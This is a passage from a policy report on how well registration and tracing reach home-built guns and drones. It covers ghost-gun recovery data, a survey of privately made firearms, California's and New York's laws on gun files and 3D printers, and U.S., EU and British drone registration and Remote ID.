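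Old stock probably slowed the decline. According to court documents cited by the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, a single company sold more than 200,000 unnumbered kits into the state in about six years. California crime guns with a sale date on file are recovered a median of about seven years after their last recorded transaction, and people will go on using guns they built from those kits long after the kits have left the market. The 2025 count was still more than four times the 2019 count.

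Some criminals may also have switched to other guns. Police recovered 341 ghost guns from violent gun crimes in California in 2021 and 204 in 2023, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers from those crimes rose slightly. Total recoveries fell, but they would have stayed level if everyone had switched. Among guns without serial numbers, handguns dropped by 42% between 2021 and 2025, but rifles and shotguns rose from 2,297 to 2,450. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention thinks this may reflect a move to rifles whose receivers people finish on desktop milling machines. Anyone with such a machine or a 3D printer doesn't need a kit seller.

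The two sets of rules and the lawsuits probably reduced the supply of kits, and so the number of ghost guns used in crime. Falling crime and the end of the pandemic boom also contributed to the decline, and nobody has measured how much of it the federal rule caused.

### Guns in people's homes

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) used a national survey to estimate how many home-made guns Americans own. In December 2024, the polling firm Ipsos invited 21,907 members of a panel built to represent American adults, and 59% completed the survey. Of these, 4,059 owned a working gun, and 138 of the gun owners had at least one privately made firearm.

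Scaled up to the population, that comes to about 2.9 million owners, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for the luck of the sample) of 2.2 to 3.8 million. The average owner had 3.5 such guns, which gives a total of about 10.1 million. That total is much less certain than the number of owners. Fletcher and colleagues left one respondent, who reported owning 100, out of the average. Including him would raise the total by more than a quarter, to 12.8 million. The interval around the average runs from 1.8 to 5.2 guns, which for 2.9 million owners gives a total of about 5 to 15 million.

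About a third of the guns came from kits and nearly a third from unfinished frames or receivers. Owners printed another 16%, machined about 11% from raw material and made the rest in other ways. Roughly half, or 4.9 million, had no serial number. The recoveries police reported to ATF over seven years total less than 1% of the estimated stock.

The owners in the survey also differ from the people police take such guns from. Where ATF knew the possessor's age, 39% of the home-made guns recovered in 2022 and 2023 came from people under 25. In the survey, only 15% of owners were under 30. Compared with other gun owners, they were nearly twice as likely to be veterans and more than twice as likely to have carried a loaded gun in the past month. More than half owned at least six guns. People who own a gun illegally are presumably reluctant to tell a pollster, and the survey excluded minors.

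To look for a change over time, Fletcher and colleagues asked each owner about the home-made gun they had acquired most recently. They compared 40 people who had acquired one in the previous two years with 91 who had last acquired one before that.

| Latest home-made gun | Past two years (40 owners) | Earlier (91 owners) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a serial number | 68.9% (51.7 to 82.1) | 53.8% (42.2 to 64.9) | 0.14 |
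| Owner had a background check | 67.2% (48.7 to 81.6) | 45.2% (33.9 to 56.9) | 0.046 |

The percentages are weighted to match the population, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its P value is below 0.05, so the rise in background checks is barely significant and the rise in serial numbers is not.

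Both changes are in the direction the federal rule was meant to produce, but 40 people is a very small group. Each person accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, so a few different answers could have erased the significant result or created a second one. Fletcher and colleagues say they had too few owners to analyse the rule's effect directly. They also did not ask whether the gun came through a dealer. Everyone in the recent group acquired their gun after the rule took effect, but the earlier group includes anyone who did so in the rule's first few months, which would blur the comparison a little.

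The survey question was also broad, asking whether any of a respondent's guns were "assembled from a kit, 3-D printed, or otherwise put together from parts". Someone who bought a numbered AR-15 receiver from a dealer and built a rifle around it could reasonably answer yes, though that receiver would have required a serial number and a background check even without the new rule. Some of the 5.2 million home-made guns with serial numbers are probably of this kind, so the figure is not a count of builders who obtained a serial number for their gun.

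Even on a generous reading, 31% of the most recent guns had no serial number and a third of their owners had no background check. Some of these cases are legal, because the federal rule does not apply to people who print or machine a gun for personal use.

### Asking builders to come forward

California's law is the most direct test of whether builders will register a gun that nobody else knows about. Since 1 July 2018, anyone without a manufacturer's licence who wants to make a gun must first apply to the state's Department of Justice for a serial number. The department runs a background check, and the builder must engrave the number on the gun within ten days of making it. People who already owned an unnumbered gun generally had to apply by 1 January 2019, and new residents with one must apply within 60 days of moving in.

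According to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, the state received serial-number applications for 7,784 guns between 2018 and the end of 2023, while police recovered 37,064 ghost guns, nearly five times as many. Applications were highest in 2018, at 1,939, as the deadline for existing owners approached. They did not rise with the boom in kits. The state received 1,252 applications in 2021, when ghost gun recoveries peaked, and 840 in 2022.

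Even if police had found every unregistered home-made gun in California, the state would have received applications for only 7,784 of 44,848 guns, or 17%. The real rate must be far lower. The 7,784 applications equal about 4% of the 200,000 kits from one company. This comparison is rough, because the periods don't match exactly, some buyers never finished their kits, and some applicants had built from other firms' parts. But if a quarter of the kits never became guns, the figure would still be only about 5%. The hypothetical registry in the first section assumed that 10% of home builders register, which now looks optimistic for guns.

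There are several likely reasons why so few people applied. People barred from owning guns, the law's main targets, cannot comply because applicants must pass a background check. Buyers who chose a kit to avoid leaving a record have no reason to create one afterwards. Applying protects law-abiding hobbyists from prosecution, but that matters only if police come across the gun. Some owners may never have known they had to apply.

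The law may have been useful to police even so. It made possessing an unnumbered home-made gun an offence, so officers could act without first proving that the owner had used it for anything else. Arrests for illegally making an unnumbered gun also rose, from 37 in 2019 to 369 in 2023. This benefit comes from the ban on unregistered guns and would exist even if the registry were nearly empty. Whether registering home-made guns has ever helped solve a crime is unknown, because the state counts a home-made gun with a valid number among ordinary numbered guns.

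Maryland tried a different procedure, in which licensed gun dealers did the marking. Under a law that took effect on 1 June 2022, owners had until 1 March 2023 to have a dealer mark any unnumbered gun or unfinished frame, according to the Maryland State Police's *Registration Of Unserialized, Privately-Made Firearms In Effect As Of June 1, 2022* (2022). Since that deadline it has been illegal to possess such a gun unless it carries a number and the owner has registered it with the state police, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Dealers already keep records and can engrave metal properly, but owners have to take an unregistered gun into a shop and explain it.

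Gun-rights activists told the television station WUSA9 that Maryland had too few qualified engravers for everyone to comply in time. Paul Brockman of the group Maryland Patriot Picket also predicted that criminals would not register and would keep getting kits from other states. Legislators who backed the law admitted that they had no reliable estimate of how many ghost guns were in the state. The closest thing to an estimate came second-hand from a county prosecutor, who told WUSA9 that, according to the attorney general, companies had shipped 12,000 ghost guns into Maryland in a single year.

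There appears to be no public count of the guns registered under the Maryland law, so we can't tell whether sending builders to a dealer works better than asking them to write to the state.

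## What changes when guns are printed from files?

The rules on gun kits depend on a company selling the kit. Regulators could require Polymer80 to number its frames, check buyers and keep records because it sold the kits. Someone who prints a frame at home buys a general-purpose printer and some plastic, and downloads the design for free. The shop that sold the printer also sells to schools and model makers, and has no reason to ask what a customer plans to make. The federal rule places no duty on the shop or on someone who prints a gun for personal use.

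Most people who print guns in the United States print the frame, which is legally the gun, and buy the barrel and other metal parts, so nothing they buy is legally a firearm.

State lawmakers have therefore looked for other people to regulate. California and New York have chosen people who publish gun files and people who make or sell printers, and California has also chosen people who sell barrels.

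| Point of control | Law | Who has to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | California AB 1263 | Anyone who distributes gun files | In force since January 2026 |
| File | New York budget act | Anyone who distributes gun files or keeps them to share | Signed May 2026 |
| Printer | New York budget act | Anyone who sells or delivers a printer | Waiting for a working group |
| Printer | California AB 2047 | Makers and sellers of printers | Waiting for an industry standard |
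| Barrel | California SB 704 | Barrel sellers and gun dealers | Partly in force, background checks from July 2027 |

These laws are meant to stop people from printing guns, and none of them puts a printed gun into a registry. If someone prints one anyway, police have no more to trace than before.

### How common are printed guns?

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, which won the August 2026 ruling against the kit rule, published the first design for an almost fully printable gun, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the US State Department ordered the company to remove the files, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Later designs are more dangerous. In 2020, a German designer using a pseudonym released a semi-automatic gun intended for people in countries where regulated gun parts are hard to buy. Police have since found copies in several European countries, and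 rebels in Myanmar have used the gun against the army.

Nobody has good figures for what share of the guns American police recover were printed. The federal count of home-made guns does not list printed guns separately, according to an Associated Press report (Lieb, 2026). Polymer80 products dominated the Los Angeles and San Diego sample from 2020 and 2021, which leaves little room for printed guns. Owners in the national survey had printed about a sixth of their home-made guns, but the survey covered guns people own, not guns police recovered.

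The figure campaigners quote most often is a 1,000% rise in recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024. It comes from Everytown and, according to *AB 2047* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the state's printer law, it covers major cities. An elevenfold rise can start from very few guns, and police were also getting better at recognising printed guns.

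The individual cases are easier to assess. In a submission to the Senate committee, Everytown listed a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and a man on probation for domestic violence whose printer was running when officers came in. Police think the man who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, cited a case that is weaker evidence about printing, a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. She said 150 of the guns had "obliterated serial numbers", which suggests that factories had made most of them.

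### The file

Since 2024 California has let state and local government lawyers sue anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers, with exceptions for the armed forces and police. AB 1263 extended this law from 1 January 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025). The term now includes files for barrels, silencers, large magazines and devices that make a gun fire automatically. People harmed by unlawful distribution can also sue. If a website offers gun files to unlicensed Californians and encourages them to share the files or make guns, the law presumes its owner is liable unless the owner proves otherwise.

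AB 1263 also made it a crime to knowingly help someone make a gun unlawfully, and a conviction generally brings a ten-year ban on having guns. The offence is broad because California forbids anyone without a manufacturer's licence to make any gun with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. A kit builder could apply for a serial number, but applying does not make a printed gun legal, so California has no registration point for guns that private people print.

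In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew. The California Department of Justice's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of publishing gun files with step-by-step guides, and of running a platform where designers submit their work for testing and approval. If that is right, gun files have central suppliers much as kits did, and a lawsuit can shut one down. But closing a file supplier cuts off supply less completely than closing a kit company, because people can still use and copy the files they have already downloaded.

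States also have to show that a ban on files does not violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, considered Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's ban. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the decision, the First Amendment can protect computer code, but code is inherently functional, so whoever claims protection must show that the code is expressive. A federal court in Florida applied the same reasoning in CTRLPew's case against Chiu and found too little evidence of expression. Both decisions favour the states, but a court could still rule differently when someone publishes a file to make an argument or illustrate a news story.

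According to *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026), New York's original bill made sharing gun files a felony, but legislators reduced it to a misdemeanour and added an exception for people who reasonably believe that the recipient won't print the parts illegally. Mir, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes these laws, points out that the exception clearly covers sending a file but may not cover keeping one with the intention of sending it. A researcher could therefore be at risk before sharing a file, even if sharing it is protected.

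### The printer

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first American law on blocking software in printers on 27 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026), it was part of a budget act that also dealt with drones, car insurance and immigration enforcement. The law will forbid anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as technology that keeps the printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer also includes machines that cut material away, such as desktop milling machines.

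The ban does not start until officials have finished several steps:

1. State agencies and the state university system convene a working group within 90 days of the law taking effect. Its members must include experts in additive manufacturing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and consumer product safety.
2. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including ways to make the software hard to circumvent.
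3. The state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to issue rules.
4. The sales ban begins one year after the rules.

If every step takes as long as the law allows, the ban will begin in about the spring of 2029. It may never begin, because if the working group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. Mir complains that the group has no duty to work in public or to protect consumers, so it may decide in private what the law requires.

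Once the ban applies, the attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and a gun business that breaks the law owes $5,000 for each product. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) allows a customer to buy an unblocked machine only with a state gunsmith licence, a federal firearms licence and written permission from the attorney general.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2047 four months later, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The June draft set firm dates and would have required printer makers to certify each model, banned the sale of uncertified models from December 2029, allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. None of that is in the signed text, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces.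 The law instead depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards for industry.

From July 2027 at the latest, the California Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology in printers. If the department finds that a published standard shows blocking to be technologically feasible, it has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If a standard is in place at a July 2027 check and the department takes the full 24 months, the ban would begin in mid-2030. A standard published just before July 2029 could delay it until 2032. If there is none by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check, although the law does not forbid it to.

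Reports that the law exempts existing printers, such as *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026), are a little misleading. The signed text has no rule about owning or using a printer, so people can keep the ones they have. But it forbids selling any printer without the blocking technology, or transferring one for payment, and it doesn't exempt old machines. The June draft exempted private resale of printers bought before the state published its list. Under the signed law, a Californian who sells a ten-year-old printer to a neighbour after the ban begins would be breaking the law, unless the department uses its power to add exceptions. The only exception already in the law is for printers that the entertainment industry uses exclusively to make props.

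Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, written for the printing news site Fabbaloo, thinks AB 2047 will have no effect. He believes reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and legislators can claim a victory without changing anything. He may be right about the outcome, but another conditional California gun law has moved forward. Under a 2023 law, pistols sold by dealers must stamp a microscopic code on each spent cartridge from 2028 if the state finds the technology viable and available. Bonta's department investigated and announced in July 2025 that it was viable. The department made that technical judgement itself, whereas under AB 2047 it can do nothing until an outside body acts, and printer makers have little reason to hurry that body.

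### Can software recognise a gun part?

The usual proposal is to compare each file with a library of known gun parts and refuse any file that is too similar. New York's law lets the state build such a library, add scans of guns that police have seized and share it with printer makers. In Lieb's report, Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Everytown told the California Senate that the technology already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, called geometric search "mature", though his company would presumably gain from a mandate.

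Printing specialists tend to be more sceptical. Weinberg (2026) has researched the subject for more than a decade and used to oversee trust and safety at a large printing service, where he had to work out which orders were gun parts. He accepts gun control as legitimate for the sake of argument but objects on technical grounds, because mechanical parts look alike. According to the trade site 3D Printing Industry, he notes that a gun component can closely resemble part of a door hinge or a tool housing. Mir gives pipes and an S-shaped wall hook as examples of lookalikes.

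Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly block harmless objects, because few people print guns. Let p be the share of print jobs that are gun parts, s the share of those that the software blocks, and a the share of harmless jobs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is then

s·p / (s·p + a·(1 − p))

Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software blocks 90% of gun parts and 1% of everything else. In a million jobs it would block 90 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so fewer than one blocked job in a hundred would be a gun part. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless job in 10,000, it would still block about 100 harmless objects along with the 90 gun parts. The real share of jobs that are gun parts is unknown, but it must be small. A printer could let users override false alarms, but gunmakers could then use the override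 too.

Designers can reduce false alarms by blocking only close copies of known files, but the software would then miss altered files, and the EFF argues that small alterations take very little skill. Bauer-Kahan's June draft addressed this trade-off by requiring the state to set acceptable rates for false alarms and missed files, and it said that the standards could not demand perfect detection. The signed laws give no error rates and leave the question to the experts. Both laws define blocking technology as capable of "ensuring" that no unchecked file is printed, which is a demanding test if read literally.

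Where the check runs also matters. Many printers work without an internet connection. A check inside the printer works offline, but its library goes out of date unless the owner installs updates. A check on a company's servers can use the newest library, but customers must send the company everything they print, including unpublished inventions. The June draft also allowed a design in which the printer accepts jobs only from approved software. The EFF worries that this would lock customers in to one company, which would have little incentive to correct its mistakes. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, says he understands the policy goal but compares the idea with digital rights management, the software locks that media companies use against copying, because both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing.

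The software's effectiveness depends largely on whom it has to stop. Everytown's cases include many teenagers, and a 15-year-old who downloads a popular design and finds that the printer refuses it may well give up. Barros Farrar's Syracuse law review article, *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this as a bet that friction will deter people. The EFF argues that once one skilled person gets around the software, they can publish the result for everyone else. Regular updates to the library would partly address this, since popular new files would soon be added, but the library would always be somewhat behind.

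Existing printers weaken the case for blocking more than clever designers do. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing puts the number of printers worldwide at more than 3 million, and neither law requires anyone to alter a printer already at home. His association supports both states' bills, yet he told Lieb that the approach is "not going to work". No state has tried blocking, so there is no field evidence on whether it works. It might deter casual users who buy new printers, but it would probably do little to stop workshops that sell guns.

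### The barrel

A barrel is hard to print because it has to withstand the pressure of each shot, so most people who print a frame buy the barrel. Until 2026, Californians could buy barrels online without a background check. In its reasons for the new barrel regulations, the California Department of Justice writes that this let minors and people barred from owning guns make their own.

Printing lets people make guns without a seller, and SB 704 brings a seller back by regulating sales of loose barrels. Since 1 January 2026, a licensed gun dealer has had to complete every such sale in person, so online shops must send barrels to a dealer in the state. Buyers must be at least 18 and legally allowed to have a gun. From July 2027, they will generally have to pass an eligibility check, and dealers will have to send the state an electronic record of each sale. A first or second violation is a misdemeanour,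 and prosecutors can charge later ones as felonies.

The drafters seem to have learned from 80% frames. They define a barrel to include any printed, cast or machined piece that someone can readily complete as a barrel, and anything a company markets for that purpose, so a company cannot escape the law by selling an almost finished barrel.

The barrel law helps keep guns from people barred from having them, but it does little for tracing. The department's summary mentions no duty to put a serial number on a barrel, so an officer who finds a printed pistol has no number to look up. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft also describes a rule that the department must not keep the buyer's details once the check is complete and the dealer has delivered the barrel. If that rule survived, the state keeps no lasting record of the sale.

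SB 704 still has a practical advantage over AB 2047. Gun dealers already have premises and licences and already check buyers, and the law does not depend on any new invention. It also burdens people who want a barrel rather than everyone who wants a printer. Its main weaknesses are that people can get barrels from other states and can build some designs, such as the German one of 2020, without any regulated part.

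### Countries that register every owner

Britain and Germany show what printing changes in countries where records of ordinary guns are nearly complete. In Britain, owning a rifle or shotgun requires a police certificate, and Parliament banned almost all handguns in 1997. Germany has had a national register linking licensed guns to their owners since 2013. In both countries, making a gun without permission is a serious crime, whether or not the gun has a serial number. So a British officer who finds a printed pistol doesn't need to ask whether its owner is a hobbyist, as an officer in much of the United States would have to.

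The registers have not prevented printed guns or led police to them. In 2019 a London student pleaded guilty to making one, the first British conviction of its kind. Officers had found the parts while searching his flat for drugs. In 2022 a British court jailed members of a far-right cell that had made a partly printed pistol in West Yorkshire. In October 2019 a man in Halle, Germany, tried to force his way into a synagogue with home-made guns, some with printed parts. He could not get through the door, and his guns jammed repeatedly, but he killed two people nearby.

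Strict gun laws make a printed gun more attractive to someone with no other source, and the German design of 2020 was meant for such people. But British criminals still mostly use smuggled, stolen or converted guns. The European evidence is largely individual prosecutions, so we can't tell from it how many printed guns police have missed.

In February 2025 the British government also introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess templates for printed gun parts in circumstances that suggest a link to serious crime. California's AB 1263 targets people who distribute files, but the British bill would also cover someone who had only downloaded one.

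## Does drone registration reach people who build their own?

American drone registration law covers people who build their own drones. The duty to register begins with the first outdoor flight, not with a sale, so it applies equally to home-built and purchased drones. Whether home builders comply is much harder to say, because nobody has counted them.

### Registering the person who flies

The FAA's rule of December 2015 covers drones that weigh more than 250 grams and less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms). Lighter drones are exempt only if they fly purely for recreation. The weight includes everything on board or attached at take-off, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FAA Releases Mandatory Drone Registration Interim Final Rule*. A hobbyist could therefore bring an exempt 230-gram drone under the rule by adding a camera.

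A hobbyist registers by giving a name, a home address and an email address. One registration number covers all of the hobbyist's drones, which suits home builders well because they do not have to file anything new after building a second one. The FAA also does not have to decide which part of a drone counts as the drone, as American law had to do with guns. That decision would be awkward because hobbyists often move motors, cameras and flight controllers (the small computers that keep a drone stable) from one frame to another.

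The drawback is that the hobbyist's number identifies a person, not a particular drone. If police find two wrecked drones with the same number, they know whom to ask but can't use the number to tell the drones apart.

A manufacturer can put a reminder to register in a drone's box, but someone who orders motors from one website and a frame from another may never see one.

### *Taylor v. Huerta*

A court struck down the rule for hobbyists seventeen months after the FAA issued it. John Taylor, who flew model aircraft near Washington, D.C., brought the challenge and represented himself. He relied on a 2012 act in which Congress said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft".

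Brett Kavanaugh (2017) wrote the opinion in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* for the federal appeals court in Washington. He later moved to the Supreme Court, where he joined its ruling on gun kits. He thought the drone case was easy because the registration rule was plainly a rule about model aircraft.

The FAA argued that a much older statute already required owners to register aircraft before flying them, and that it had merely stopped making an exception for hobbyists. If the court had agreed, people who built model aeroplanes at home would have been required to register for decades without knowing it. Kavanaugh replied that the FAA had never read the statute that way, and that since 1981 it had offered model flyers only voluntary guidelines. The 2015 rule introduced fees, labels and penalties of up to three years in prison for people who previously had no obligation to deal with the agency.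 He accepted that registration might improve safety, but said that only Congress could lift its ban on FAA rules for model aircraft.

Within seven months, Congress used the annual defence act of December 2017 to order that the rules "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by then, according to *That Won't Fly*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. In 2018 Congress replaced the 2012 ban with a narrower exception for hobbyists, which lets the FAA make rules on registration and remote identification.

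The dispute was about the FAA's powers, so it is poor evidence for or against registering hobbyists. But it shows that requiring people to register because they use a device takes clear legal authority over private users, whereas a duty on companies can usually rely on existing licensing or product law.

### What Remote ID broadcasts

People can read a number on a drone's body only when the drone is on the ground. Since September 2023, most American pilots have also had to use Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position by radio during flight, much as radio amateurs announce a call sign. The rule applies to every drone that must be registered, including home-built ones.

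*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) is the most useful account of how drone identification works in practice. Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University led the study, which ASSURE, a university research alliance, did for the FAA. At least once a second, the drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to send an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, and the time. Most phones nearby can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name, which it may give to police and national security officials on request.

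The pilot has three ways to comply:

| Method | Which drones | What people nearby can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in equipment ("standard" Remote ID) | Nearly all new factory-made drones, and home-built ones designed to the same standard | The drone's number and position, and where the pilot is |
| Added broadcast module | Older factory-made drones and home-built ones, if the pilot keeps them in sight | The module's number, the drone's position and where it took off |
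| Flight at a site the FAA has recognised | Any drone, if it and the pilot both stay within the site | Nothing |

Manufacturers have had to build Remote ID equipment into their drones since September 2022. FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) also requires them to file a declaration of compliance, attesting that the design meets the standard. Pilot Institute's *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones* explains that the production rule alarmed hobbyists because it begins "No person may produce". Read alone, the rule would have required every home builder to design a built-in transmitter and a system that grounds the drone if the transmitter fails.

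The FAA therefore exempted home-built drones from the production rules. It defines a home-built drone as one that "an individual built solely for education or recreation", so the exemption depends on the builder's purpose, not on how much of the work they did. Under that wording, a roofer who builds a drone at home to inspect customers' roofs does not qualify, but would if the same drone were built only for weekend flying.

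The exemption covers building the drone but not flying it. Home builders who do not want to meet the factory standard must add a module or fly at a recognised site. Only schools, colleges and FAA-recognised hobby organisations can ask the FAA to recognise a site. When the deadline for pilots arrived in September 2023, the FAA had a backlog of these applications and shops had too few modules, so the FAA put off enforcement until March 2024. Owners of new factory-made drones had little need of a module or a recognised site.

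A module suits a system that registers people, because the owner can move it from one drone to the next, just as the same registration number goes on all of them. The drawback, ASSURE points out, is that the module identifies the operator but not the aircraft. It also gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, so an officer who follows the signal may not find the pilot there.

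A drone's broadcast is useful only if somebody receives it. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the study's receivers, estimates a reception range of about 5.5 kilometres in towns and 13 in the countryside. The FAA originally proposed that drones should also report over the internet, which would have made it easier to keep a central log, but dropped the idea after objections and technical difficulties. If a drone carries drugs into a prison yard at night and no receiver is nearby, detectives will have no record of its broadcast to look up the next day.

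A drone's Remote ID signal can also be false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists identity spoofing, in which somebody transmits another drone's details, among the system's unsolved weaknesses. Home builders control the hardware and software in their drones, so a dishonest builder can send a false number or none more easily than most pilots can.

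### Police and the FAA's records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (June 2024) that local, state and tribal police knew little about the Remote ID signal and that the FAA had given them no guidance on using it. One force said the technology could help it but did not know how to use it in practice.

An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement agents about it, and those agents also worked on other matters, such as drug smuggling by air. The agents usually replied within 48 hours. Most of the flights ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes, so the pilot would usually have left before the reply came. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

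The FAA was building a link to its registration database, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app for police that would use the link. Neither agency had a timetable, and the FAA could not properly test its link because the app did not yet exist. GAO recommended that both agencies set timetables, and they agreed.

Even without a name, the Remote ID broadcast can lead police to the pilot or at least to the take-off point. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID could also help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might be part of a crime. That works best when nearly all law-abiding pilots broadcast, because if many harmless hobbyists fly home-built drones without modules, a drone that isn't broadcasting is not much of a warning sign.

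### How many drones are in the system?

The table combines the FAA's registration totals for April 2025 with its forecasts of the national fleet. The agency gave the totals to ASSURE, and the study also reproduces the forecasts.

| | Recreational | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations, April 2025 | 456,169 | 415,095 |
| Of these, with Remote ID on record | 139,166 (30.5%) | 207,665 (50.0%) |
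| Of these, using an added module | about 33,000 | about 39,000 |
| FAA's forecast of drones in 2025, low case | 583,000 | 371,000 |
| FAA's forecast of drones in 2025, central case | 1,847,000 | 1,032,000 |

More than a year after the FAA began enforcing the rule, fewer than a third of recreational registrations listed any Remote ID equipment. The other owners were not necessarily breaking the law, because some fly only at recognised sites, some have probably given up the hobby, and some may have bought equipment without updating their entry. Some owners who listed a module may also not be using it.

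Dividing registrations by the FAA's fleet forecast is a poor way to estimate coverage, because the FAA bases its forecasts on registration data. For commercial drones, this method gives 40% in the central case and 112% in the low one. For recreational drones, one registration can also cover any number of aircraft. A proper estimate would need a count of drones independent of the registry, such as a household survey like the one Fletcher and colleagues used for guns.

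The number of registered hobbyists seems to have fallen by roughly 40% since 2017, from about 760,000 to 456,169, while drones became far more common. This may be partly because registrations expire after three years, so people who lose interest eventually drop out. ASSURE also suspects that the FAA changed how it counts registrations around the end of 2022.

Manufacturers' response to the weight limit probably matters too. Several now sell camera drones that weigh just under 250 grams, which hobbyists can fly without registering. Drones of 250 grams or less made up 708 of the 2,187 drones (32%) that ASSURE could sort by weight, and their share was growing. Home builders can also stay under the limit. A threshold encourages people to make things that fall just short of it, as with 80% frames in the gun trade, although a lighter drone is also less dangerous.

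### What the field studies can count

Wallace's team put Remote ID receivers near airports and towns in Indiana and at Daytona Beach, Florida, for about a year from late 2023 and recorded more than 5,000 flights. They found a good deal of rule-breaking among pilots whose drones were broadcasting, with more than a fifth of flights going above the usual 400-foot limit. They could also plot the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

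The receivers pick up only drones that broadcast, however, so the study cannot estimate how many do not. For that, researchers would need a second means of detection, such as radar or cameras, at the same place and time. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a summary of the team's follow-on project up to December 2025, describes receivers that also pick up the position signals of crewed aircraft. Those would help researchers study near misses but would not detect drones that do not broadcast. No published field study appears to have measured the share of airborne drones that broadcast Remote ID.

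An earlier study by Wallace and colleagues gives a rough idea of how pilots treat rules nobody checks. General Aviation News (2020) reported that 19 of the 271 flights they detected, or 7%, had FAA approval for that place and time. The study predates Remote ID and covers permission to fly, which is a separate duty from registration. According to the 2025 report, some pilots hold standing approvals that do not appear in the FAA's automated system, so 7% may be too low.

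The best hint about modules comes from registration records, which Rupprecht Law examined for drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, and three smaller makers. About 62% (4,612 drones) appeared not to comply with Remote ID, and by the firm's count only 0.39% of the drones without approved built-in equipment had a module. These numbers imply a total of only about 7,500 drones, which must be a small and possibly unusual part of the registry. The owners had also bought their drones, and may have assumed that the manufacturer had taken care of the rules. Still, they had the same legal duty as home builders to add a transmitter to a drone that came without one, and nearly all of them had failed to do so even though their drones were registered.

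None of these sources gives a figure for home-built drones. The FAA's totals do not separate them, and the ASSURE study sorts drones by model, with a list that includes add-on modules such as the SkyID, which could be attached to any drone. The roughly 72,000 registrations that list a module are a poor substitute because they include many old factory-made drones and miss home-built drones that fly without a module. This evidence is weaker than California's evidence on guns, where the state at least knew how many builders had applied for a serial number.

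Drone builders seem more likely to comply than gun builders. Registration costs $5 and needs no background check, so they need not fear a refusal. Drone hobbyists have clubs with flying sites, and they fly in the open, where neighbours and police can see them. However, a module costs money and adds weight, and the risk of a penalty has been small while police could not easily look up a number. Compliance is probably higher than California's rate for home-made guns, but no one has measured it.

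### Europe and Britain

The European Union and Britain also register drone operators rather than individual drones, except for a few large or high-risk types. In the EU, people have to register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, or if it is lighter but has a camera and is not a toy. They put their operator number on every drone they fly. As in the United States, these rules cover home-built drones without any special provision.

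Britain's threshold is now lower, so someone who builds a 150-gram drone there needs a Flyer ID, while an American who flies the same drone for fun does not have to register. The lower threshold brings more home builders into contact with the regulator, but the regulator also has to inform many more people.

EU law defines home-built drones more specifically than the American rule does. A privately built drone is one made or assembled for the builder's own use, excluding drones assembled from a single ready-to-assemble kit. The kit's manufacturer therefore has to meet the product rules, much as ATF's 2022 rule tried to make gun kit companies follow the rules for gunmakers. Someone who buys the parts separately still counts as a private builder.

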